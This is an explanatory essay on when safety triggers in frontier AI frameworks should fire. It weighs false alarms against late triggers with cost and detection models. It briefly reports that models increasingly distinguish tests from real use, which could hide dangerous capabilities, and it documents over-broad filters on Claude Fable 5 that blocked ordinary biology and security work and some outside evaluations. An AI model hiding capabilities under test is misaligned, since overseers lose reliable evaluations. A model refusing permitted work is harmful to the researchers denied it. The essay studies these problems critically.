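# When AI safeguards should trigger: weighing false alarms against late triggers

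## What is a capability trigger, and how can it fire too early or too late?

A capability trigger, or capability threshold, is a stated level of AI ability at which a model's developer must put stronger safeguards in place. Triggers appear in what are now usually called frontier AI safety frameworks, documents in which companies describe how they will handle severe risks from their most advanced models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its framework in September 2023. According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers promised to write one. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science written with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted twelve companies that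 published or updated a framework in 2025. Companies use different terms, but their frameworks share a key part, the if-then commitment.

### The if-then commitment

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, described its general form in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank: if an AI model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development until they are. The commitment to delay matters because without it, a company could pass its own threshold, announce that the safeguards were coming, and continue releasing or developing the model.

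Karnofsky's example of a capability trigger is a model's ability to advise a malicious novice interactively until that person has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. He defines this roughly as giving someone with a college education, no deep expertise in the field, and perhaps $50,000 and six months a chance of success above 10 percent.

The worry behind the example is that a model could let more people make such a weapon. Few people have the expertise, and fewer still would want to make one. An expert could probably coach a beginner remotely by exchanging pictures and advice, and a model that could do the same would make that help available to anyone able to use it. The danger also depends on conditions outside the model. If suppliers of synthetic DNA controlled their orders tightly enough, even a well-advised novice might fail.

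Y has two parts. The developer may release the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from extracting the advice, and may store it only where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot do both should not release the model or even keep it, which in practice means pausing when the warning signs appear.

To carry this out, a developer needs **evaluations**, tests of what a model can do, to see how close it is to the threshold. The ideal evaluation would ask novices to build the weapon with the model's help and compare them with a group that had only search engines and textbooks, but nobody can run that test. Researchers can substitute laboratory tasks of similar difficulty that use a harmless organism, but these are slow and expensive, so most evaluations are much easier tests, such as questions about biology. Failing an easy test is good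 evidence that a model is unlikely to be a useful weapons adviser, but a model that passes may still be a long way from being one.

**Deployment safeguards** stop users from getting dangerous help from a model that can give it. Developers train the model to refuse, run automated filters over questions and answers, watch for suspicious patterns of use and vet people who need looser settings. Anthropic's October 2024 plans, which remain on its policy page (2026), included a last layer for "jailbreaks", phrasing tricks that get a model to break its rules. Staff would detect new jailbreaks and quickly patch the filters.

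**Weight security** protects the model itself. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has a copy can run the model privately and remove its refusals. A company that publishes its weights therefore gives up the protection of both refusals and weight security. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, compares refusals to guarding the front door and weight security to guarding the back. Chris Painter is policy director at METR, a nonprofit that builds tests for dangerous AI capabilities. Anthropic's plans included requiring several people to approve access to the weights, making that access temporary, and planting fake weights to catch intruders.

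Karnofsky (2024) argues in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* that if quick, inexpensive measures would cut a risk to a low level, a developer can adopt them as soon as the risk looks even somewhat plausible, without waiting for a trigger. A trigger is useful when safeguards are expensive or take long to prepare, so that applying them to every model would be very wasteful. Whoever sets a trigger is therefore deciding when to commit substantial resources to guarding against a danger that may not exist.

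### Four outcomes

The trigger either fires for a given model or does not, and that model either would or would not have been dangerous without the stronger safeguards.

| | The model would be dangerous without stronger safeguards | The model would be harmless without them |
|---|---|---|
| **The trigger fires** | Safeguards protect the public, if they are ready in time | False alarm: the developer and its users bear the cost and gain no protection |
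| **The trigger does not fire** | Late trigger: the capability goes into use or spreads unprotected | The model goes out with ordinary safeguards, at the cost of testing |

Lowering the threshold makes some late triggers timely but creates more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Better tests can reduce both errors because they sort models more accurately at any threshold. A false alarm is a mistake about a whole model, unlike a false positive, in which a filter blocks one harmless question. Even a justified trigger can introduce a filter that blocks harmless questions from biology students.

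It is hard to observe which column of the table applies. If a trigger fires, the developer adds safeguards, and no attack follows, the safeguards may have prevented one, or there may have been nothing to prevent. If the trigger doesn't fire and no attack follows, the model may be harmless, or it may be dangerous but not yet available to anyone who would misuse it. Only the worst outcome is likely to be obvious, so people on opposite sides of the argument can each treat a year without attacks as evidence for their view.

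### Why "late" is about time

The table also leaves out timing. Suppose a model already on the market becomes dangerous in January, when someone finds a better way to connect it to outside tools. Its developer tests every six months and finds out in July. The required security takes nine months to build, so it is ready the following April. This case belongs in the top left corner of the table because the trigger fired for a dangerous model, but the model was dangerous and under-protected for fifteen months. Even if the developer honours its delay clause and withdraws the model in July, users will have had the capability for six months, and anyone who copied the weights in that time will still have it.

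The delays in that story also happen in practice. Anthropic's first policy called for evaluations every three months. The company finished one round three days late, judged that the interval encouraged rushed testing, and extended it to six months. Models also improve after training through better prompting, further tuning and new tools, so a model that a developer has correctly cleared may reach the threshold later. Safeguards take time to build too, so Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment treats a commitment partly as a planning tool. A company that expects the capability in some number of years can work backwards and hire the security staff now.

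One company's trigger may fire on schedule and still be too late for the world if a rival has already released a model with the same capability. Karnofsky expects any given capability to become cheaper to produce, which brings in more companies, some of them indifferent to safeguard commitments. Open-weight models add to the problem because anyone can download their parameters and nobody can recall them after release.

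A trigger that fires eight months before any model is dangerous is a false alarm for the current model, but it gives the developer more time to prepare for the next one. A developer can deliberately accept some false alarms in exchange for this time by including a safety buffer in its commitments, so that the trigger fires when tests suggest the capability is near.

### The evidence dilemma

The danger is not well measured, which makes it harder to decide whether to accept that exchange. AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to interpret. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting predicament the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work or that do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

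According to the report, the dilemma arises because scientists cannot reliably predict or explain what a model will do, and because developers hold much of the relevant information privately. Competition between companies and slow legislation make it harder to act well even once the evidence exists.

Researchers have struggled to measure how much AI helps people make biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that one OpenAI model outperformed 94 percent of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. But studies of whether AI helps people carry out the relevant steps had mostly found small effects or none. Those studies had few participants, who may not have resembled real attackers, and used models that were soon out of date. A more recent study, using harmless stand-in tasks, found that AI helped substantially. Weapons treaties, national security law and the danger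 of publishing the findings limit how realistic such tests can be. Bengio and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether current evaluations overstate or understate the risk, so nobody can simply correct the results in one direction.

The report makes no policy recommendations, and it lists if-then commitments as one practice among many. They are attractive here because people can agree on what would count as sufficient evidence, and what should follow, before they know what the evidence will show. But a commitment does not supply that evidence, so its wording matters a good deal. A trigger that fires only once the capability is proved carries the risks of waiting, while one that fires whenever the capability cannot be ruled out carries the risks of acting early. Several developers applied stronger safeguards in 2025 on the second basis, including Anthropic with its ASL-3 measures.

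### What each side fears

When evidence is thin, people rely on their prior expectations. "Optimists" here means people who think severe danger from AI is unlikely or distant, and "pessimists" means those who think it is likely or near, though views vary within both groups. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) distinguished three kinds of people who did not share his alarm. Some think the risks are far off or far-fetched. Others think they are real and fairly soon, but expect security and safety research to keep pace, with help from more capable models. A third group accepts that the risks exist but thinks they are fairly small, and cares more about keeping the United States ahead of its rivals.

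People who worry about early triggers argue that restrictions would limit useful research, because the biology that would help an attacker also helps drug developers. They also worry that rules written for a danger that never appears may be hard to remove, and that careful companies may slow down while careless ones do not. Some doubt that anyone can usefully weigh a technology's harms and benefits in advance, since the effects of innovation are hard to predict.

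Pessimists fear irreversible harm and tests that fail to warn of it. Bengio and colleagues lend the second fear some support, reporting that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, which could let a dangerous capability go undetected. Pessimists also worry that people will treat a passed evaluation as proof of safety, and that developers will abandon voluntary promises when a large commercial opportunity appears. Karnofsky was well into this camp in 2023, when he put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend, at between 10 and 90 percent if developers built sufficiently advanced AI soon and in roughly the way they were then pursuing it.

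People who mainly worry about late triggers also have reason to avoid false alarms, and vice versa. Karnofsky feared that a badly designed pause could leave people feeling that its advocates had "cried wolf", and that development would then be faster and less careful than before. An optimist who wants AI used widely in medicine also has reason to fear a disaster, because misuse can erode trust and slow adoption, as Bengio and colleagues note.

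### Karnofsky's compromise

Karnofsky wrote in 2023 that if everyone shared his views, the world would pause general AI progress immediately. He saw no prospect of a coalition for that, but thought one could form around a conditional pause, and he called the company policies built on this idea a "robustly good compromise".

Optimists and pessimists disagree mostly about whether, and how soon, a model will be able to walk a novice through making a weapon. They disagree much less about what a developer should do once a model can. Both sides can therefore sign a commitment that applies only once the capability exists, each relying on its own forecast. People who expect the danger soon expect strong safeguards soon, while those who think it is far off or will never come expect little beyond running evaluations, as Karnofsky put it in 2024. Painter argues similarly that if the sceptics are right,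 the policy requires no interventions, and if they are wrong, the company has a response prepared. Signers also don't have to agree that the listed conditions are the only ones that would justify a pause.

Karnofsky also claimed a benefit that does not depend on the forecasts, because promising not to proceed without safeguards gives a company a reason to build them. Painter reports seeing firms put more staff and attention into security as a result.

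Karnofsky disclosed that his spouse is the president of Anthropic and that through her he had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. A reader may reasonably discount his enthusiasm for policies that let those companies continue. In the same post, though, he argues that company policies are not enough and that regulation should almost certainly be stricter than what companies impose on themselves.

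People who doubt the risks of AI give up little by accepting a capability trigger as long as it doesn't fire for harmless models, but people who fear those risks will find it worthwhile only if it fires in time for dangerous ones. Karnofsky conceded in 2024 that it will probably never be possible to fully rule out that a given model has the feared capability, and that people who think the risks are huge and imminent are unlikely to find the framework conservative enough.

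## Where should a threshold sit if both errors can be priced?

The simplest way to place a trigger is to put a price on both errors and compare them. Let C be the cost of a false alarm to developers and users. Let L be the loss from a late trigger, which is the harm the safeguards would have prevented minus what they would have cost. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, given the available evidence.

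Firing the trigger is a mistake only if the model is harmless, so the expected cost of firing is (1 − p) × C. Holding back is a mistake only if the model is dangerous, so the expected cost of holding back is p × L. Firing is cheaper whenever p × L exceeds (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to:

**p > C / (C + L)**

The threshold depends only on how much worse a late trigger is than a false alarm. If a late trigger is 99 times as bad, a developer should act once the chance of danger passes 1 percent. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 percent. These ratios are invented, since real estimates of the harm from either error are scarce and disputed.

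At a threshold of 1 percent, a model that barely sets off the trigger has a 99 percent chance of being harmless. Someone who accepts L = 99 should therefore expect most borderline triggers to be false alarms, and a string of them does not prove that the threshold is too low.

L includes only the harm that the safeguards would prevent, so the threshold should be higher when they are less effective. Suppose a disaster would cause a loss of 100 and using the safeguards a loss of 1. If the safeguards always prevent the disaster, using them is worthwhile when its probability is above 1 percent. If they work only half the time, the probability must be above 2 percent.

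### From probabilities to test results

Developers never observe p directly. They see test results, so the rule is more useful when it refers to evidence. The link is the **likelihood ratio**: how many times more probable a test result is if the model is dangerous than if it is harmless. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, multiplies the odds of danger before the test by the likelihood ratio to give the odds afterwards. The cost rule recommends acting when those odds exceed C/L, so a developer should act when:

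**likelihood ratio > (prior odds against danger) × C/L**

A pessimist and an optimist may agree about how the test works but have different beliefs before seeing the result and disagree about how bad a late trigger would be.

| | Pessimist | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of danger before testing | 5% | 0.5% |
| Odds against danger | 19 to 1 | 199 to 1 |
| Cost of a late trigger, with C = 1 | 99 | 9 |
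| Acts when the chance of danger passes | 1% | 10% |
| Acts when the likelihood ratio passes | about 0.19 | about 22 |

The optimist needs evidence about 115 times as strong as the pessimist does. A factor of roughly 10.5 comes from their different beliefs and a factor of 11 from their different views of the stakes. If they settled only one of these disagreements, their evidence thresholds would still differ by a factor of about ten.

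A bar below 1 means that the pessimist would act without a test, because a 5 percent chance of danger is already above the 1 percent threshold. The pessimist would decide not to act only after a test result about five times more probable from a harmless model than from a dangerous one.

Suppose nine in ten dangerous models would pass a biology quiz, and so would three in ten harmless ones. A pass then triples the odds that a model is dangerous, and a failure divides them by seven. The pessimist triggers the safeguard after a pass but not after a failure, which lowers their estimate of the chance of danger to below 1 percent. The optimist never triggers it, because even a pass raises their estimate only to about 1.5 percent. Most real evaluations are easy tests of roughly this kind, so they can change what a pessimist does but not what an optimist does.

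A better test can lead people to the same decision even if they still disagree about the probability. If a harder test let through only 4 percent of harmless models, a pass would have a likelihood ratio of 22.5. Both people would then trigger the safeguard after a pass but not after a failure. After a pass, one would put the probability at roughly 54 percent and the other at roughly 10 percent.

Tests can also miss a capability that exists. In *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model a set of tests ordered by the severity of the danger each can detect. They estimate a model's danger as the highest level at which any test detects it. They assume that a model always fails tests of abilities it lacks, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. If detections occur at a constant rate r per unit of danger, the chance that the tests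 have caught a model that is a distance d past the threshold is 1 − e^(−rd). That chance is zero when the model crosses the threshold and grows as the model moves further past it.

In this model, a clean set of results has a likelihood ratio of e^(−rd), where d is how far an AI model is past the line. With r = 1, clean results would satisfy the pessimist that an AI model is not about 1.65 units or more past the line, but would do little to rule out that it has just crossed it.

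### When waiting improves the evidence

Developers test repeatedly, and a capability absent in March may be present in September. Statisticians have a theory for this kind of problem, quickest change detection, which they also apply to failing machines, epidemics and network intrusions. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) sets out the version of the problem that Albert Shiryaev solved in the 1960s.

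Something changes at an unknown moment, with a fixed chance ρ of changing in each period if it has not done so already. Before the change, observations follow one known pattern, and afterwards they follow another. The observer wants to raise an alarm soon after the change but not before it. After each period the observer does two things:

1. Raise the probability that the change has happened from p to p + (1 − p)ρ, to allow for the time that has passed.
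2. Multiply the resulting odds by the likelihood ratio of the new observation.

The alarm goes off the first time the probability that the change has already happened reaches a fixed level. Shiryaev proved that no other rule with the same chance of a false alarm has a shorter average delay. According to *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), an observer who will accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm can set the level at 95 percent.

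The threshold should fall as the penalty for delay rises. *On the Informativeness of Measurements in Shiryaev's Bayesian Quickest Change Detection* (2019) includes a penalty, c, for each period in which the change goes unnoticed. If p is the probability that the change has already happened, ρ the chance that it happens in the next period if it hasn't yet, and C the cost of a false alarm, then raising the alarm now has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. Waiting one period and then raising it has an expected cost of p × c for the delay plus (1 − p)(1 − ρ) × C for a false alarm. Waiting is better as long as the odds that the change has happened, p/(1 − p), are below ρC/c.

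Suppose a dangerous change has a 1 percent chance of happening each month and a false alarm is as bad as ten months of unnoticed danger. The observer should wait at least until the probability of danger reaches about 9 percent. If unnoticed danger becomes twice as bad, that minimum falls to about 5 percent. The best alarm level may be higher, because waiting can look better when the observer plans several months ahead instead of one.

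Veeravalli and Banerjee's simulations show roughly how much delay it takes to avoid false alarms. In them, the change shifts the average observation by one standard deviation, a fairly clear signal, and ρ is 1 percent.

| Chance of a false alarm | Average delay, in observations |
|---|---|
| 12% | 6.9 |
| 5.9% | 8.9 |
| 0.56% | 13.9 |
| 0.056% | 18.6 |

Each tenfold cut in false alarms delays detection by another four to five observations. A developer who made one observation every six months and accepted a 12 percent chance of a false alarm would learn of the danger about three and a half years late on average. Running many different tests in each round shortens the delay, provided they supply separate information. Veeravalli and Banerjee give an example with a much fainter signal, a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, in which the alarm comes about 500 observations after the change.

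As the observations become less informative, the best rule gets closer to raising the alarm on a fixed date, when enough time has passed that the change has probably happened, whatever the tests show. For an observer who accepts a 10 percent chance of a false alarm, that date comes after 22 months if the monthly chance of the change is 10 percent, and after 19 years if it is 1 percent. With poor tests, a pessimist and an optimist who use the same optimal method would therefore disagree only because of their starting assumptions.

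Shiryaev's formula fits AI triggers imperfectly because it assigns the same penalty, C, to an alarm one day early as to one ten years early. A developer whose safeguards take nine months to build would want a trigger that fires nine months ahead, so C should depend on how early the alarm comes.

### When a step cannot be undone

Waiting is worth more when one of the choices is permanent. Arrow and Fisher (1974) made this argument about land development in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, explains that they assumed information about the consequences would arrive over time whether or not anyone built. Someone who builds now can no longer act on that information, which strengthens the case for postponing. Quasi-option value is the value of what one learns by delaying an irreversible commitment. The OECD lists three conditions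 for it: uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more.

Publishing a model's weights meets the first two conditions and sometimes the third. Suppose publication would bring benefits of 10 if the model is harmless and losses of 100 if it is dangerous, and the chance of danger is 5 percent. Publishing now has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, so it is better than never publishing. But suppose a year's delay would reveal whether the model is dangerous and cut the benefit from 10 to 9. The developer would then publish only if the model proved harmless, for an expected value of 0.95 × 9 = 8.55, nearly twice that of publishing now.

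*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) applies this reasoning to the spread of generative AI through an economy. In the model, the new technology grows faster than the old one but may cause a disaster, and some industries that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes a future one less likely. The best course is to adopt the technology slowly at first, in the sectors where misuse would do least damage, and speed up later.

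The worked example assumes a 20 percent initial chance that the technology is disastrous. A disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive, and half the industries using the technology by then could not stop using it. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology raises growth by 0.6 percentage points, and almost 60 years if it raises growth by 1.8 points. Faster growth slows adoption because the damage from misuse grows with the technology's power, while a short delay makes little difference over the long run. The planner has no particular dislike of risk, so all of this caution comes from learning and irreversibility.

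The conclusion depends heavily on how people learn about the danger. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, this information arrives at the same rate however many industries adopt the technology, though they acknowledge that early use might speed up learning. AI developers learn from both testing and public use. A company can test an unreleased model for months, but it can find out what millions of users will try only by releasing it.

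Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model both learning by doing and learning by waiting. They find that the best safeguard against a company whose interests differ from society's is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the technology may advance in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. No other rule gives a better worst-case result across what the company might privately learn and how much it might stand to gain. A company that chooses to go slower than the cap preserves the option of stopping, which also benefits everyone else. In the model, the regulator and the company start with the same prior belief about the danger, so the result does not settle disagreements between people with different priors.

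Koh and Sanguanmoo also think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. A pessimist could reply that a few years without a disaster are weak evidence. On Acemoglu and Lensman's numbers, three such years would lower a 20 percent estimate only to about 18 percent.

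Optimists can also use the theory of irreversibility. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, points out that lasting environmental damage is a reason to act before the evidence is complete, but that the unrecoverable costs of a policy, such as equipment that firms must buy, are a reason to wait in case the damage turns out to be small.

In one of Pindyck's models, uncertainty about future damage raises the level of harm at which a permanent policy becomes worthwhile. With a 4 percent discount rate and a harm estimate that fluctuates by 20 percent a year with no trend, the harm must be twice what an ordinary cost-benefit test would require. If the estimate fluctuates by 40 percent a year, the harm must be 3.7 times what that test would require.

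Someone worried about bad AI rules can make the same argument about a statute or a licensing agency, which may be very hard to undo once firms and officials have adapted to it. Charles Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, cites political inflexibility and sunk costs as reasons for less strict environmental policy, and reports that these effects often outweigh the irreversibility of the damage.

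If each camp counts only the irreversibility that worries it, their thresholds move further apart. Suppose the pessimist doubles L from 99 to 198 because nobody can recall published weights, and the optimist triples C from 1 to 3 because rules stay in place after the reasons for them are gone. The pessimist's threshold drops from 1 percent to 0.5 percent and the optimist's rises from 10 percent to 25 percent, so the ratio between them grows from ten to about fifty.

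They may still agree about particular actions. For example, both have a reason to prefer that a company keep its weights private for six months rather than release them irrevocably or adopt a rule it cannot drop. The delay preserves option value because the company can still choose either step later.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

The cost rule gives a probability, but company frameworks define their triggers as capabilities. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) distinguish these capability thresholds from **risk thresholds**, which are limits on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm.

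Other industries use risk thresholds routinely. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

Koessler and colleagues recommend using a risk threshold to help set the capability threshold. A company first decides how much risk is acceptable, then maps how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and finally looks for the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit.

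Suppose a company will accept an added risk of one biological attack per 10,000 years, and expects one serious novice to attempt an attack with its model every ten years. The model may then raise that person's chance of success by no more than a tenth of a percentage point. Karnofsky's example of a trigger, a success rate above 10 percent, would allow a risk 100 times the company's limit. It would fit the limit only if such attempts came no more than once every thousand years. A company that sets a capability threshold is therefore making an assumption about how many people would try to misuse the model, even if it never states it.

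A risk threshold applies the same measure to different dangers, so a company can avoid spending heavily on one while neglecting a larger one. It also commits the company to a standard before it knows its results. Koessler and colleagues noticed in 2024 that companies setting capability thresholds seemed to consider whether an ability could cause great harm but not how likely that harm was, which can make triggers too strict.

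Koessler and colleagues advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, because nobody can estimate the risks of AI reliably. There are few past incidents to learn from, and companies know what models can do while governments know more about who might misuse them. A company that must stay under a risk limit also has a reason to produce low estimates. Until the estimates improve, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not settle them.

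Some people have proposed using a risk threshold directly anyway. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) studies a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, to cap existential risk at 1 percent per company per month, with outside assessors judging the risk. A risk of 1 percent a month compounds to about 11 percent over a year.

Gan considers a regulator that promises both to keep risk under a ceiling close to this one and to let no advance arrive more than 12 months late, so that a rival cannot take the lead. Using the AI Futures Project's judgments as inputs, Gan finds that without further safety research, the most capable model would carry about 57 times the permitted risk. Bringing the risk under the ceiling would take at least 17.2 months, even if a company put all its computing power into that research. Development would take 18 months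 at full speed, so the 12-month limit on delay allows at most 30 months in total.

The regulator can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57 percent as productive as Gan assumed, and nobody has measured its productivity. Whoever sets the ceiling must choose it before knowing how much delay it will cause, so C is uncertain, as are p and L.

### Where the calculation breaks down

The cost rule always gives an answer, but people need inputs they can defend. The first difficult input is the prior, the estimate of danger before testing. Karnofsky puts the chance of a world run by misaligned AI at 10 to 90 percent. The odds at the two ends of that range differ by a factor of 81, so one person's uncertainty about one danger could move the bar nearly as far as the 115-fold gap between the optimist and the pessimist above.

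The statistician Gary Lorden developed a version of quickest detection that doesn't require the parties to agree on a prior, meaning how likely the danger is. They agree instead on how often they will tolerate a false alarm, such as once in ten years, and then look for the rule with the shortest worst-case delay. Veeravalli and Banerjee report that the best rule by this standard is CuSum, which keeps a running total of the evidence. The tolerable rate of false alarms still depends on how the parties weigh the two errors.

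Whoever sets the threshold would also need to know how dangerous models perform on the tests, because a likelihood ratio compares how likely a result is from a dangerous model and from a harmless one. For biological weapons, nobody has a sample of models known to be dangerous. Developers can measure how often apparently harmless models pass a test, but the figure for dangerous models is a guess, and people are likely to disagree about it much as they do about the prior.

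Extreme losses can make testing pointless. If L is a million times C, the threshold is a probability of danger of about one in a million. Someone who starts with a 1 percent estimate of danger would need the model to pass a test that misses fewer than one dangerous model in 10,000 before standing down. No available evaluation comes close to that, so the safeguard triggers for every model. Optimists can also point to enormous losses from false alarms, such as cures that arrive decades late or a hostile government that takes the lead. When both losses are enormous and speculative, their ratio could be almost anything.

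Even industries with long records disagree about how much risk of a rare disaster is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

The two errors may not belong on one scale. In one of Gan's scenarios, a company pauses capability work to build up its safety knowledge and then resumes development. The chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed, but customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of services. Gan doesn't convert the risk and the lost value into a common unit. The cost rule requires that conversion, so somebody has to decide how much lost service is as bad as a given chance of catastrophe.

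The rule also treats the two losses as though the same person bore both. A developer bears much of the loss from a false alarm, through lost sales and slower work, while strangers would suffer most of the harm from a late trigger. If a developer agrees with the pessimist that L is 99 but would bear only a tenth of that loss, its own threshold is 1/(1 + 9.9), or about 9 percent, while society's is 1 percent. If it would bear only a hundredth, its threshold is about 50 percent.

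Acemoglu and Lensman reach a similar conclusion about whole industries. They find that firms adopt a risky technology too early when they ignore part of the damage, and they propose taxing its use or temporarily banning it in the sectors where misuse would do most harm.

An official may have the opposite incentive if the public would blame her for a disaster but would never notice a medicine that arrived late. If she shares the optimist's view that L is 9 but feels only a tenth of the harm from a false alarm, her threshold falls from 10 percent to about 1 percent, close to the pessimist's.

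## What does a false alarm cost, and who pays?

In the cost rule, C, the cost of a false alarm, is a single number that adds up losses to different people. The developer pays for extra computing and staff time, users lose legitimate work, customers wait longer for products, and everyone may come to trust later warnings less.

Most available figures come from models that may have been dangerous, since developers rarely put costly safeguards on models they are sure are harmless. The figures are still useful, because a filter costs as much to run, and blocks as many biology students, whether or not the model could help a terrorist.

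### Computing and refusals

The best-measured downsides are those of Anthropic's filters, called Constitutional Classifiers. These smaller AI models read a user's questions and the main model's answers, and stop the exchange if it looks like weapons work. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted topics, such as high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals.

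Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, first built a prototype filter that was hard to break but refused far too many questions. They then trained a more practical version, which blocked over 95 percent of jailbreak attempts in automated tests, compared with 14 percent for the same model without filters. The practical version needed 23.7 percent more computing and refused an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary traffic, or about one question in 260.

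A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a design that needs much less computation. The earlier system ran one classifier on every question and another on every answer. The new one starts with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers that the main model has already produced while writing its answer, so it adds almost no computation. The probe sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to a separate classifier that reads the question and answer together, and the system refuses only if the combined score is high. A harmless question that the probe flags therefore usually gets a second check instead of a refusal.

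| System | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | Share of ordinary traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation: separate question and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| One classifier reading the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Two classifiers, the cheaper one first | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Probe first, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.005 |

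Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1 percent extra computing on traffic for its Claude Opus 4 model and an 87 percent fall in refusals since the first paper, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent. These two rates aren't quite comparable, because the 0.38 percent is an increase in refusals, while the 0.05 percent is the share of queries the filter flagged, which may include some that the model would have declined anyway. The newest design mainly saves computing. Most of the fall in refusals came before it, since the previous generation had already reached 0.073 percent.

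That saving can change when a trigger should fire. Suppose C were only the computing bill, and it fell twentyfold. The optimist in the previous section would then act at a probability of danger of about 0.55 percent instead of 10 percent. A pass on the easy biology quiz, which raised the optimist's estimate only to about 1.5 percent, would then fire the trigger, although the optimist's view of the danger has not changed.

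This holds only for safeguards as cheap as a narrow filter. Better classifiers don't reduce the cost of halting development. Cost estimates also go out of date quickly. A developer who made a decision in January 2025 based on the 23.7 percent figure would have greatly overestimated the cost of running filters in 2026.

### What happened when the filters widened

The refusal rates above are for filters that cover a few weapons topics. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with much broader filters. Fable 5 is the public version of Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations because of its skill at hacking and biology. When Fable 5's filters detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to train a rival model on Fable 5's answers, they sent the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user. Anthropic had previously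 blocked only a narrow selection of questions related to biological weapons, but it now diverted most requests about biology and chemistry. It said the filters triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, and warned that they would catch some harmless requests.

Users complained at once. According to Silicon Canals, reporters at The Verge and Business Insider found that Fable 5 handed off questions about mRNA vaccines and even "What are mitochondria". A researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation, reported that the filter triggered on practically the first message of new coding sessions. The Silicon Canals article misquotes Anthropic as saying that the filters trigger in more than 95 percent of sessions, so its other details call for some caution. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*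 reproduces a post by Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, saying that the word "cancer" set off the filter.

Security researchers had similar trouble. According to SC Media, Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, wrote that Fable 5 rejected anything even loosely related to security, including a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, another researcher, said that asking it to "write secure code" was enough.

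These are anecdotes from people annoyed enough to post, but Anthropic's own account supports them. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users. Its reason was that misuse in biology could be catastrophic and that dangerous work can look like ordinary research. Developing a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen it protects against.

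An average across all sessions shows little about which users false alarms harm most. Suppose one user in 25 works in biology, and the filter interrupts 90 percent of their sessions and nobody else's. The overall rate would be 3.6 percent, which fits Anthropic's figure, but the model would be nearly useless to the biologists. False alarms do the most harm to people whose legitimate work most resembles an attacker's, including many who could use the model to develop medicines.

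Two months after the launch, Anthropic rewrote the list of permitted and forbidden topics with advice from outside experts and retrained the filter, which cut biology-related handoffs by about 85 percent in its tests. Patients and students benefited most. Fable 5 still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, so it remained unsuitable for professional biology or drug development. Its successor, Fable 5.1, produced fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but Anthropic reported that the new model's filters were still more likely to trigger than those on the less capable Claude Opus 5.

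OpenAI's biology safeguards put a similar burden on scientists. In its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, the company acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers" and offers vetted institutions a less restricted service.

Fable 5's filters also made the model harder to evaluate. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate it because it refused some test questions or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one programming benchmark, the handoff rate was 100 percent. Some testers also held back their private questions because Anthropic now kept all traffic for 30 days. Outside tests are among the few checks on a developer's claim that a model is or isn't dangerous, so a safeguard that blocks them makes it harder to decide when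 the next safeguard should trigger.

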